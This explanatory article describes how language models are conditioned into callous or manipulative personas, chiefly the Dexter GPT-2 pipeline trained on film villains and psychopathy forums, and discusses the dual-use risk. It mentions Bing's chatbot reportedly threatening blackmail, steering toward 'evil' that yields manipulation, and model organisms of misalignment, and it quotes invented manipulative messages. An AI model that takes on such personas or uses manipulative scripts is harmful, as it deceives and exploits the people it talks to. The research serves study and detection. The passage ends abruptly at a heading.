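# Language models fine-tuned to write in callous or manipulative personas: methods, evidence and dual-use risk

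## What a persona is in a language model, and what makes one callous or manipulative

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one word at a time, using statistical patterns from an enormous body of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A persona is the character a model writes as, which is a stable pattern of beliefs, tone and choices in its text. Developers train their models to write as a polite, helpful assistant, but the same model can produce other characters. Researchers have produced much nastier ones, in some cases by training a general model further on film villains' dialogue and posts from internet forums about psychopathy.

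These dark personas come in two main kinds. A callous persona shows indifference to harm to others, or pleasure in it. A manipulative persona influences others by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, and its tone may be warm. People tend to conflate the two, partly because psychologists often find both tendencies in the same person.

### Next-word prediction

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reduce the function of a language model to one question: given a stretch of text, what is likely to come next, if the text came from the same source as the public internet? The units are tokens, meaning words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In symbols, the model computes a probability distribution

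$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$$

where $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens so far and $w_{n+1}$ is the next one. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A reply of three hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until its predictions come close to the words that actually follow in the training text. Predicting those words well takes more than grammar, because what comes next usually depends on who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that a Claude model completed after pre-training alone. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he is also seeking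 it, and David gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance. Writing a plausible version of that story requires some model of what each character knows and wants. Predicting a forum thread likewise requires some model of each participant's style, temper and aim.

The training text contains novels, screenplays, biographies and interview transcripts by a vast number of authors, so a model that predicts all of it well can continue a text in the manner of almost anyone who appears there, including the villains.

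The character a language model plays depends on the text so far. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, guesses for a while, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never settled on one at the start. On their account, personas work the same way. The model can still produce any of a range of characters consistent with the conversation, and each new line narrows that range. Users can therefore push a chatbot, deliberately or by accident, into playing a character its designers never intended. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it had threatened them with blackmail and professed love for them.

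Shanahan and colleagues hold that such episodes do not reveal a real model, because a language model has no authentic voice underneath its roles. Marks and colleagues are less certain: they find the persona view useful for predicting what assistants do, but leave open whether some source of goal-directed behaviour exists outside the persona. On either view, a cruel sentence from a model is weak evidence of hidden malice in the program, since the preceding text may have made a cruel speaker likely.

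### Three ways to condition a persona

Persona conditioning means making a model write as a given persona. The easiest way is to put an instruction in the prompt, the text that the model continues. A bakery might open every conversation on its website with a hidden paragraph about Rosa, a cheerful shop assistant who knows the bread and avoids politics. The most likely continuation is then what Rosa would say. The survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) describes this as the predominant approach to role-play, because it is simple, effective and needs no training. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the model stops writing as Rosa when the paragraph is removed, and it can gradually fall out of character in a long conversation.

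Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of text. It changes the model's weights, so the persona persists without any instruction. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with versions of it fine-tuned into different personalities. All of them refused when asked where to buy steroids. The original declined in one flat sentence, the sarcastic version made a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the caring version gently suggested healthier approaches. Fine-tuning changed the manner of the refusal but not the decision to refuse, so a model's nasty or pleasant tone doesn't prove that its conduct will match.

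The third method, steering, changes the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights untouched. At each token the model's layers produce long lists of numbers. As Lambert explains the procedure, researchers collect responses that show a trait and responses that suppress it, average the internal activity over each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, $\mathbf{v}$. While the model writes, they add a multiple of it to the activity $\mathbf{h}$ at a chosen layer:

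$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

Increasing $\alpha$ strengthens the trait, and a negative value suppresses it. A company could run one model for all its customers and turn up "outgoing" for those who like to chat. Worse traits can be adjusted the same way. In Lambert's illustration of a direction for "evil", a setting of 0.5 gives slightly less ethical advice, 1.5 brings suggestions of manipulation and deception, and 2.5 produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Steering can also weaken the default character as a whole. When researchers working with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, steered three openly available models away from their usual assistant persona, some of the models took on whatever role the prompt assigned and invented names, human backstories and years of professional experience.

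Anyone with a chat window can try instructing a model to adopt a persona. Fine-tuning requires the weights, or a developer who offers it as a service, and steering requires access to the model's internals while it runs. Nothing in these three methods limits them to good characters. Lambert points out that the training methods companies use to give assistants an appealing personality can instil any trait.

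In 2018 the PersonaChat dataset supplied conversations between people who each played a character from a profile of a few short sentences. The aim then was a chatbot that did not contradict its own profile. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Oscars of AI Theater*, trace the field from this concern with consistency to the portrayal of full characters, which larger models made possible. In 2023 Park and colleagues put "generative agents" into a simulated social world, each with a name, age and personality written into its prompt. The same year Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, used training instead of prompts. They rewrote the profiles of figures such as Beethoven, Cleopatra and Julius Caesar as experiences, trained models on them and then interviewed the models. By May 2026 *PersonaArena* (2026) could draw on a long list of role-play models and benchmarks, including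 tests of whether one language model is fit to judge another's role-play.

### The Dark Triad and clinical psychopathy

Researchers usually take their descriptions of callous or manipulative personas from personality psychology. The most common source is the Dark Triad, a term Paulhus and Williams introduced in 2002 for three related traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence* (Galán, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) defines each trait in its subclinical form, as it varies among ordinary people. Machiavellianism is a cynical, strategic outlook in which manipulation is an acceptable means to personal ends. Narcissism combines an inflated self-image with entitlement and a need for admiration. Subclinical psychopathy involves callousness, blunted emotional response, impulsivity and a readiness to break rules.

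Some psychologists have argued that outside the clinic these three traits are really one. The Paulhus Lab disagrees, and its *Dark Personalities* page reports important distinctions between them. The dispute affects how the traits are measured. *Introducing the Short Dark Triad (SD3)* (Jones and Paulhus, 2013) presented a brief questionnaire that has since become a standard instrument. Respondents rate 27 statements, nine for each trait, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements include "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" for psychopathy and "I have been compared to famous people" for narcissism. Participants in *Neural fingerprint of the dark triad*, who took a German translation, averaged about 2.3 per item on Machiavellianism, 2.7 on narcissism and 2.1 on psychopathy, which gives a sense of ordinary scores.

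*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) notes that people's SD3 scores are stable over time, but that recent studies find the scale poor at telling the three traits apart. The SD3 also has no subscale for everyday sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, which some psychologists add as a fourth trait to make a "Dark Tetrad". A persona that delights in cruelty could therefore score lower on the SD3 than its text would suggest.

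Clinical psychopathy is a narrower concept. Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026), in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, define it as a syndrome of personality pathology that includes manipulation, callous disregard for others' rights, poor control of anger and persistent antisocial behaviour. They distinguish it from antisocial personality disorder because many people with that diagnosis are not high in psychopathic traits. The traits lie on a continuum, so any line between clinical and subclinical is partly a convention. The usual threshold is 30 out of 40 on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a set of 20 items that an assessor scores from an interview and case files. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults and estimated a prevalence of 4.5 per cent across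 all instruments, but only 1.2 per cent by the PCL-R.

No large collection of writing by diagnosed psychopaths exists, so Neuman, Kozhukhov and Vilenchik (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Modeling Human Personality*, used fictional killers and forum posts for their Dexter pipeline. A model could not qualify for the diagnosis, because the PCL-R includes items on juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, and a model has no such history. "Psychopathic" text from a model is text that resembles what people associate with the trait, and those associations may come largely from films.

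### Two kinds of empathy

Cognitive empathy is the ability to recognise what others think and feel. Affective empathy is sharing those feelings, or caring about them. Suppose a man wants to borrow money from a lonely neighbour and never repay it. He needs cognitive empathy to notice that she is lonely and guess which words would comfort her. If he also felt some of her distress at being cheated, the plan would become unpleasant for him. Without affective empathy, he would still understand her but wouldn't feel that discomfort. *Empathy at the Heart of Darkness* treats perspective-taking as essential for predicting and manipulating other people, and links affective empathy to the inhibition of violence.

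The popular image of the psychopath as a brilliant reader of people fits this story rather too well. Shukla and Upadhyay pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants and calculated the average correlation of each dark trait with each kind of empathy (on this scale 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one):

| Trait | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.13 |
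| Machiavellianism | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| Psychopathy | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Affective empathy is weaker than cognitive empathy in every row, as the theory predicts. But people high in psychopathy also report below-average cognitive empathy, with individual correlations ranging widely, from −0.04 to −0.57. Much of this evidence is self-reported, and Shukla and Upadhyay note that self-reports may measure the motivation to empathise more than the skill. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* discusses a brain-imaging experiment by Meffert and colleagues in which adults with psychopathy passively watched clips of a hand being hurt. They showed little of the neural activity that accompanied their own pain, but when the experimenters told them to imagine what the person felt, their responses resembled those of the comparison group. People with psychopathy may therefore be able to empathise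 but do so only when they have a reason to. This interpretation is somewhat speculative, but such an ability would be enough to manipulate others.

The averages also obscure a subgroup that psychologists call "dark empaths", people who combine high dark traits with preserved empathy. Galán and colleagues looked for such profiles among 324 adults, most of them in Spain, and compared how members of each group said they treated their partners. Physical and psychological violence was most clearly elevated in the group with high dark traits and low empathy. The group with high dark traits and intact cognitive empathy had the highest estimated score for monitoring and controlling a partner online, but did not differ significantly from the low-empathy group on that measure. This pattern roughly matches the division between open cruelty and quiet control, though the researchers recruited through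 WhatsApp contacts and call the findings preliminary.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, extend the argument to machines. They observe that work on artificial empathy concentrates on inferring people's states and does not develop any capacity to share them, which leaves an opening for manipulation. The analogy has some force, since a model that predicts text well can often predict which sentence will comfort or hurt someone. But a lack of affective empathy cannot be the whole explanation for manipulation, and much depends on the persona the model is writing as. A model in its ordinary assistant persona has no demonstrated affective empathy either, and it mostly uses the same predictions to be helpful.

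### Callous text and manipulative text

Two invented messages show the difference. The first is callous:

> "Your dog died, so what? Stop snivelling and get back to work."

The second is manipulative:

> "You're the only one kind enough to understand, so please don't tell your sister about the loan."

A reader can recognise the contempt in the first from the words alone, and a simple program that looks for hostile language has a fair chance of catching it. The second contains praise, a "please" and no insult, but its purpose makes it exploitative. The flattery creates an obligation, and the request for secrecy keeps the person most likely to object from finding out. Somebody planning a surprise for the sister might write nearly the same sentence in good faith. To judge it, a reader needs to know whether the writer means to repay the money, and often needs to see the messages before and after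 it.

The categories can overlap, since a threat may be both cruel and manipulative, but a message can also belong to only one. David's lukewarm reference for Linda probably contained no unkind word. A model that has learned to sound like a film psychopath may produce many variations on the first message and hardly any on the second, and anyone who measures success by hostility will not notice the gap.

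### Dual use

A method or text is dual-use if it can be used both to protect people and to harm them. For example, two thousand messages that praise a person, isolate them and then ask for money would help a bank train software to warn its customers, but a fraudster could use the same messages as scripts.

Models that write in callous or manipulative personas have several legitimate uses. The most direct is detecting abuse, because they can supply examples for training a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) when real ones are scarce and often private. Novelists and game designers may want them for writing convincing villains. Trainee therapists, probation officers and police interviewers could practise on a simulated patient or offender without putting a real person at risk. Safety researchers build "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately induced fault, to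 study under controlled conditions how the fault arises and how to detect it. Lulla and colleagues have this last use in mind.

These users need different kinds of text. An openly contemptuous villain may be enough for a game designer. But a fraud detector trained only on openly contemptuous text will miss the warm messages that fraudsters send, and a trainee interviewer learns little from an offender who shows his contempt immediately. Fraud detection and interview training need persuasive examples, which are also the most useful to an abuser.

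## Training a model on fictional psychopaths and forum posts

Neuman and colleagues needed thousands of example sentences to train a program that recognises psychopathic language. They had no large collection of psychopaths' own writing, so they generated the sentences with Dexter, a fine-tuned version of GPT-2. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019, and it was already dated when their paper appeared in January 2023. Dexter is now mainly of historical interest, but it has few parts, so it is easy to see how each one shaped the persona.

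### The shortage of real text

Some samples of real psychopathic offenders' speech exist. *Hungry like the wolf* (Hancock, Woodworth and Porter, 2013) compared how 14 psychopathic murderers and 38 other murderers described their crimes. *The Linguistic Output of Psychopathic Offenders During a PCL-R Interview* (Le, Hare and colleagues, 2017) analysed the speech of 21 psychopathic offenders and 45 others. These samples are large enough for counting words but far too small for training a language model. Enlarging them is slow because a trained assessor has to diagnose every speaker. Neuman and colleagues doubt that paid crowd workers could label text instead, since recognising a personality type takes expertise.

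Engineers who lack examples often turn to data augmentation, which means making new training examples out of existing ones. This is easy with pictures: a mirror image of a dog is still a dog. It is harder with sentences, because cutting or rearranging words tends to break them, and swapping in synonyms yields near copies. Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues (2019), in *Do Not Have Enough Data?*, proposed a method called LAMBADA, in which a language model writes whole new sentences. It has four steps:

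1. Train a classifier on the few labelled sentences available.
2. Fine-tune GPT-2 on the same sentences, each with its label in front.
3. Give the tuned model a label and let it write, until there are ten times as many sentences as needed.
4. Keep the sentences that the classifier assigns to the right label with the most confidence.

With only five examples per label, the tuned model wrote plausible airline queries, such as "show me the cities served by canadian airlines".

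Neuman and colleagues gave LAMBADA 20 sentences with a clear psychopathic character and asked it for 200. It produced 100 unique sentences, most of them copies or simple paraphrases of the original 20. This is probably because a statement like "People are selfish" has no slots that a model can keep refilling, whereas a flight query has slots for cities, times and airlines. A large model can also easily memorise 20 short sentences.

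### The Dexter corpus

To get more text, Neuman and colleagues did without labels. They collected the lines of three fictional killers: the Joker, Patrick Bateman from *American Psycho*, and Dexter Morgan, the television character the pipeline is named after. They added all the text from three Reddit forums, r/psychopath, r/sociopath and r/antisocial. They then spell-checked the collection and removed emojis, duplicates, links and spam, which left 1,320,552 tokens, roughly the length of ten novels.

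They report only the total number of tokens, not how many came from scripts and how many from forums. Two films can contribute only a small part of a million tokens, so most of the text must come from the forums and from *Dexter*, which ran for eight seasons. The proportions matter because a television killer's monologue is written very differently from a forum user's description of their own personality, and the model will tend to reproduce whichever is more common.

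Nobody labelled individual sentences as psychopathic or not, so the training text included any r/psychopath visitor's question about whether an ex-boyfriend might be a psychopath.

### Fine-tuning by next-word prediction

The version of GPT-2 they used has 1.5 billion weights. Fine-tuning continued the task of its original training, predicting the next token, but on the Dexter corpus alone. Anaby-Tavor and colleagues write the quantity that training reduces as

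$$J_\theta = -\sum_j \log P_\theta(w^j \mid w^{j-k}, \ldots, w^{j-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $w^j$ is the token that actually comes next, and the tokens after the bar are the $k$ tokens before it. The sum is large when the model gives low probability to the words that people (or screenwriters) really wrote.

If a forum post contains the words "I felt nothing", and the model gives "nothing" a probability of 0.02 after "I felt", that word adds 3.9 to the sum. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make "nothing" more likely. If its probability later reaches 0.10, the same word adds only 2.3. The model uses the same weights to predict every other sentence, so the adjustment also makes similar words more likely after similar openings, which is how the model learns to write lines that weren't in its training data.

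Neuman and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 10,000 steps, using four passages of text per step. If every passage filled the model's maximum window of 1,024 tokens, it processed about 41 million tokens, equivalent to about thirty passes through the corpus. They used Google Colab, which offers free computing power, so even in 2023 a researcher could give a model a dark persona at almost no hardware cost.

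Fine-tuning of this kind leaves the model's grammar and vocabulary largely intact but changes which continuations are most likely. With LAMBADA, users can choose the kind of sentence the model produces by changing the label. Dexter offers no such control. Its training shifted the whole model towards the corpus, so even an ordinary prompt may produce a dark reply.

### Forty seed sentences

Neuman and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model 40 seed sentences to continue. Yair Neuman, the team member with expertise in personality, wrote all of them. He based them on the *Psychodynamic Diagnostic Manual*, a handbook for clinicians that describes each personality type partly by its core beliefs about self and others. Twenty of the sentences express beliefs that a psychopath might hold about the self, such as "I take advantage of others whenever I can", and 20 express beliefs about other people,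 such as "Human beings are weak". Of the numbers tried, 20 was the smallest that gave good results.

The model completed each seed 200 times, which produced 8,000 candidate sentences. The team then filtered and ranked them using rules and a word list.

The seeds are poorly suited to eliciting manipulative text, because none of the 40 addresses a particular person, asks for anything or offers a compliment. "I enjoy manipulating others' emotions to get what I want" describes manipulation but would not manipulate anybody. It reads like an item from a clinician's checklist put into the first person, and a real manipulator would be unlikely to send it to a target. A model given a confession is likely to continue in the same way, so the seeds favour openly callous text over the warm, self-serving messages that manipulation usually involves.

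### How the software picks each word

Because the software draws each word at random, one seed can yield 200 different completions. The temperature, top-k and top-p settings control how often it picks unlikely words. Neuman and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.7, a top-k of 50, a top-p of 0.90 and a length of 50 after two psychologists had judged a random sample of the output.

Temperature, $T$, sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software raises each one to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1:

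$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Top-k 50 then keeps only the 50 most probable tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. From those, top-p 0.90 keeps the most probable tokens, adding one at a time until they account for at least 90 per cent of the probability.

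Here is an invented example for the opening "Manipulating people makes me feel", in which the model considers only six words:

| Next word | Model's probability | After temperature 0.7 | After top-p 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| powerful | 40% | 50% | 53% |
| alive | 25% | 26% | 27% |
| good | 15% | 12% | 13% |
| safe | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| guilty | 6% | 3% | 0 |
| purple | 4% | 2% | 0 |

A top-k of 50 has no effect on a list of six words. For top-p, the probabilities of the first three words add up to 88 per cent and the fourth takes the total to 95, so the software keeps four words and drops the last two.

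The cut is meant to remove words like "purple". Unlikely words are often nonsense, and they are hard to avoid in a long completion. If each token had a 5 per cent chance of being one, only about 8 per cent of 50-token completions would contain none. But the cut also removes "guilty", which makes sense and is the only word in the table that suggests remorse. Settings like these favour whatever is typical of the training text, so if the corpus presents a stereotype, the output will be somewhat more stereotyped than the corpus.

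Sampling settings may also account for part of LAMBADA's poor results. When Neuman and colleagues later ran a full comparison of LAMBADA and Dexter, they set LAMBADA's top-k to 10 and top-p to 0.85, which leaves fewer words to choose from. If the 200-sentence trial used the same values, they caused some of the repetition in LAMBADA's output.

### Before and after

Fine-tuning clearly changed GPT-2's output. Given "I feel like a hunter seeking a prey", the original model continued with "I don't want to be a bad person." After fine-tuning, it continued with "I don't care about it, I just want to kill and eat." For "People are selfish", the original model generated a denial, while the fine-tuned model generated "when we see someone in pain, we don't really want to help him". ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained as an assistant, responded to the hunter prompt with an explanation that people are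 not prey instead of continuing it.

Neuman and colleagues selected these examples and chose openings that a normal and a psychopathic speaker would finish differently, so the examples show what the model could do but not how often it did it. In another completion, after "I take advantage of others whenever I can", the fine-tuned model wrote of having "a very low empathy for others". That voice may come from the forum posts, since few people talk like that unless they have read about psychopathy, as users of a forum on the subject presumably have.

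### What the corpus stands in for

Screenwriters wrote part of the corpus and anonymous forum users wrote the rest, and no patient knowingly contributed. Each group differs from diagnosed psychopaths in its own way.

*Psychopathy and the Cinema* (Leistedt and Linkowski, 2014) assessed whether the villains of 400 films released between 1915 and 2010 were clinically believable. Leistedt and Linkowski excluded 274 as too caricatured or fantastic. They write that the typical Hollywood psychopath is highly intelligent and stylish, holds a prestigious position, never loses control and has an unrealistic talent for killing. Real psychopaths generally lack these traits, especially in combination. They kept Bateman and classed him as a classic primary psychopath, so he is a defensible choice. However, they based their diagnoses on watching films.

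The Joker is a stranger choice for one of Dexter's three models of psychopathy, because he may not be a psychopath. Skryabin (2021), in *Analysing Joker*, applied standard diagnostic criteria to the 2019 film and found a lonely, timid man with narcissistic personality disorder, some psychopathic traits and uncontrollable laughter that probably resulted from a head injury. He could not diagnose antisocial personality disorder, because the film gives no evidence of the required behaviour before the age of 15. Demas and Tillot (2020), in *Pathological laughing and psychotic disorder*, also attribute psychotic symptoms to the character, including an imaginary love affair with a neighbour. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality and is distinct from psychopathy, though Leistedt and Linkowski point out that some of cinema's most famous "psychos" are psychotic.

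Another problem with forums is that anyone can join. Alexander and Wang (2025), in *Topological data mapping of online hate speech, misinformation, and general mental health*, used Reddit communities to represent psychiatric disorders and relied largely on each community's stated topic. They acknowledge that a community may not represent the disorder it names and may develop jargon unrelated to it. They also cannot know which users had a diagnosis, as Neuroscience News reports in *Online Hate Speech Resembles Mental Health Disorder Language*. As a partial remedy, they combined several communities for each disorder where possible, to reduce the influence of any one community's quirks. Dexter's use of three forums has a similar benefit, but the self-described psychopaths on all three may share the same mistaken idea of what a psychopath sounds like.

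The small studies of real offenders suggest that the idea is mistaken. In the study by Hancock and colleagues, psychopathic murderers used more cause-and-effect words such as "because", spoke more about food, drink and money, and described their crimes in less emotionally intense language than the other murderers did. Le and colleagues also found less emotional expression, along with few words about anxiety and frequent use of "you know". By contrast, one of Dexter's completions expresses a desire to kill and eat, and another an "abundance of rage". The comparison is not quite fair, since the prisoners were answering an interviewer's questions and Dexter's seeds invite declarations. There may also be no single psychopathic voice for a model to learn, because the wider research is less consistent than these two studies suggest. *The Emotional Lexicon of Individuals Diagnosed with Antisocial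 Personality Disorder* notes that earlier work on that related diagnosis found emotional language to be rich in some studies and impoverished in others. *The Differentiation of Narrative Styles in Individuals with High Psychopathic Deviate* identifies two styles among people with high scores for psychopathic traits, one emotional and digressive, the other reserved and repetitive.

Everyday writing by people with dark traits may be even harder to recognise. For *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025) paid 114 Reddit users to complete a personality questionnaire and, with their consent, collected almost 57,000 of their comments. After correction for the number of tests, no dark trait was significantly related to how toxic a person's comments were. The team also tried an existing formula that estimates psychopathy from word use, but its results had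 almost no correlation (−0.03) with the questionnaire's score for a calculating, callous and manipulative style. They caution that their sample was too small to detect subtle effects and that the formula was designed for a more impulsive form of psychopathy. Unlike the Dexter text, these comments come from people whose traits had been measured. Most of the comments seem unremarkable, so a detector trained on fictional villains might not recognise real people with these traits.

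The callous forum posts and film dialogue in the Dexter corpus are still reasonable material for training a model to sound callous, but they are much weaker evidence of how psychopaths write.

### From fine-tuning to prompting

Within eighteen months, Neuman had dropped both the corpus and the fine-tuning. For *A Data Set of Synthetic Utterances for Computational Personality Analysis*, Neuman and Cohen (2024) prompted GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model, to write the sentences directly. The sentences covered five personality types: depressive, obsessive-compulsive, paranoid, narcissistic and antisocial psychopathic. Removing duplicates left 4,972 utterances.

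The researchers worried that simply asking for psychopathic sentences would produce caricatures. They reasoned that a narcissistic 35-year-old chief executive would talk differently from a narcissistic 90-year-old grandmother, so they first had GPT-4 invent 100 American characters who differed in age, gender, profession, education, culture and family circumstances. In a second prompt, they described a personality type and one of the characters, and asked for utterances in that character's dialect, slang and tone.

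One resulting persona is an 84-year-old farmer's widow with a psychopathic personality. She says young people take her for "a sweet ol' granny", but she is always looking for a way to get what she wants, and a handyman who tried to overcharge her left with nothing. She is a more believable manipulator than anything in Dexter's published examples, because she has a pleasant manner and a victim. However, she boasts about the trick to a third party, so the text doesn't include what she said to the handyman, which a fraud detector would need.

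The psychopathic utterances were also among the least convincing. A language model that Neuman and Cohen used to check whether each utterance authentically expressed its intended type accepted at least 97 per cent of the depressive, narcissistic and paranoid ones, but only 65 per cent of the psychopathic ones and 63 per cent of the obsessive-compulsive. When GPT-4 scored the utterances on all five types, the psychopathic ones averaged slightly higher for narcissism (3.66) than for psychopathy (3.56), which Neuman and Cohen attribute to the known overlap between the two types. Two trained graduate students did much better, matching the intended labels closely and agreeing with each other 95 per cent of the time, but they saw only 100 utterances, drawn from those that GPT-4 had scored as the clearest cases.

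Prompting also makes the source of the persona harder to inspect. Anyone can list the sources used to train Dexter and object to one of them, such as the Joker. GPT-4's portrayal of a psychopath comes from its vast training text, which very probably includes the same films and forums along with clinical writing, in proportions that outsiders cannot check. Neuman and Cohen trained a small classifier on their clearest utterances and tested it on scripts from *Game of Thrones*. It gave higher psychopathy scores to the sadistic Ramsay Bolton and Joffrey Baratheon than to two other characters. This result is encouraging for game designers, whom Neuman and Cohen name among the likely users, but it is much weaker support for using the utterances to study real people, because the writers of the series meant viewers to recognise both men as monsters.

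## Filtering and ranking the generated sentences

Neuman and colleagues generated 8,000 completions with the fine-tuned GPT-2, more than they needed, and models of that generation often repeated themselves or broke off mid-sentence. The team used software to discard some sentences by simple rules, then score the rest for how psychopathic they sounded and select which to keep. This selection helps shape the persona, because researchers who chose differently from the same completions could end up with quite different characters.

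### The six filters

Neuman and colleagues barely explain their rules, but the purposes are fairly easy to infer. The examples in this table are invented.

| The rule removes | Example | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences containing "psychopath", "sociopath" or "antisocial" | "My ex says I'm a psychopath." | To stop a classifier from relying on the label |
| Duplicates | The same sentence twice | To avoid counting one sentence many times |
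| Sentences of fewer than three words | "I do." | To remove fragments with almost no content |
| Sentences that end in a stop word | "I hurt people because the" | To remove sentences that break off |
| Sentences with neutral or mostly positive sentiment | "Everyone at work is kind." | To keep the tone dark |
| Simple paraphrases | "Humans are weak" beside "People are weak" | To keep the collection varied |

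Without the rule against label words, a classifier could do well in training by detecting the word "psychopath". It would then flag a worried post that calls someone's brother a psychopath and miss a threat that doesn't contain the word. Dexter faced this risk because the forums in its training corpus are about psychopathy and their users constantly use the word.

Stop words are very common words such as "the", "of" and "because". The model stopped writing at a fixed maximum length, so many completions probably ended halfway through a sentence, and a final "the" is an easily checked sign of that. But standard lists of English stop words also include "me", "you" and "them", so a filter that removes completions ending in any listed word would also delete "I did it all for you", a complete sentence that a manipulator could plausibly write.

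The team used Sentence-BERT to find paraphrases. This model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then discard one sentence from any pair whose lists are too similar. This guards against the near copies that LAMBADA had produced.

The researchers used NLTK, a free language-processing library, to estimate how positive and how negative each sentence was. The other rules mainly clean the data, but this sentiment rule is also based on the assumption that a psychopathic sentence sounds unpleasant.

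### The psychopathic vector

The ranking method predates Dexter. Neuman, Assaf and colleagues (2015) explain it in *Profiling School Shooters* using the word "depressed". Software searches a large collection of text for the word and counts the adjectives that appear within a few words of it. If "anxious" appears six times and "angry" three times, the point (6, 3) represents the meaning of "depressed". Counts for other neighbouring words add more coordinates, and the full list of coordinates is a vector. Words with similar neighbours have vectors that point in similar directions.

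For Dexter, the team looked up "psychopath" in iWeb, a collection of about 14 billion words from websites, and found the words that occur near it significantly more often than chance would predict. Yair Neuman then chose 28 of them to form what the team calls the "psychopathic vector". Grouped by subject (the grouping is not Neuman's), they are:

| Subject | Words | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and crime | criminal, dangerous, hunt, kill, killer, murderer, prison, rape, rapist, terrify, terrorize, torture, victim, violent | 14 |
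| Personality and mental state | antisocial, insane, narcissistic, psychopath, sadistic, sociopath | 6 |
| Deceit and influence | charming, liar, manipulate, manipulative | 4 |
| Moral condemnation | evil, monster | 2 |
| Other | empathy, sexual | 2 |

The 28 words, including "monster" and "liar", are ones other people use to describe psychopaths rather than ones psychopaths use themselves. None relates to food, drink or money, the subjects that stood out in the psychopathic murderers' own accounts.

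The list also contains the three label words that the filters ban. A sentence therefore can't reach the top by calling its speaker a psychopath, but it can by using other words that often appear near "psychopath" on the web.

To rank the sentences, the software represents each one as a vector too and measures the angle between it and the psychopathic vector. The measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{t}}{\lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{t} \rVert}$$

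Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the sentence vector and $\mathbf{t}$ is the target vector. The numerator multiplies their matching coordinates and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A small example needs only three coordinates, which might stand for violence, deceit and warmth. (The coordinates of real word vectors rarely have such neat meanings.) Let the target be (0.8, 0.6, 0). Sentence A, a threatening lie, is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Sentence B, an affectionate lie, is (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and the scores are:

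$$\text{A: } 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0 = 0.96$$

$$\text{B: } 0.8 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.36$$

B has exactly as much deceit as the target but no violence, and its warmth moves it away from the target without adding to its score. If B were pure deceit, (0, 1, 0), it would score 0.60. A purely violent sentence, (1, 0, 0), would score 0.80.

The method can give a high score to a sentence that contains none of the 28 words, provided that the sentence's own words occur in similar contexts. But it handles negation poorly. In the 2015 study, the software represented each text by its most frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives, so "I have empathy" and "I have no empathy" would look the same. *The Differentiation of Narrative Styles in Individuals with High Psychopathic Deviate* cites several studies in which psychopathic speakers used more negations than other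 people, so if Dexter's score worked the same way, it ignored a possible clue.

### From 8,000 candidates to 1,735

After filtering the 8,000 candidates, the team kept the 50 highest-scoring completions for each of the 40 seeds. This would have given 2,000 sentences, but they ended up with 1,735, or 21.7 per cent of the candidates.

The other 265 completions are missing because, for some seeds, fewer than 50 of the 200 completions passed the filters. The team kept every completion that passed for these seeds, so the ranking made no difference to them. A seed can fall short by at most 50, so at least six of the 40 seeds must have done so, each losing more than 150 completions to the filters.

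Neuman and colleagues do not report which seeds these were. "I am seeking thrill and excitement" may be one, since it is likely to produce cheerful continuations, which the sentiment rule would remove. But a seed that repeatedly produced the same gloomy sentence would also have yielded too few usable sentences.

The quota of 50 per seed was a sensible precaution, because in a single ranking of all 8,000 sentences, seeds about hunting and violence would probably have taken most of the places, and duller ones such as "I am unreliable and irresponsible" might have been lost. For most seeds the quota determined how many sentences were kept, so the figure of 21.7 per cent does not measure quality. The team reports no human reading of the final set.

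### A bias towards open cruelty

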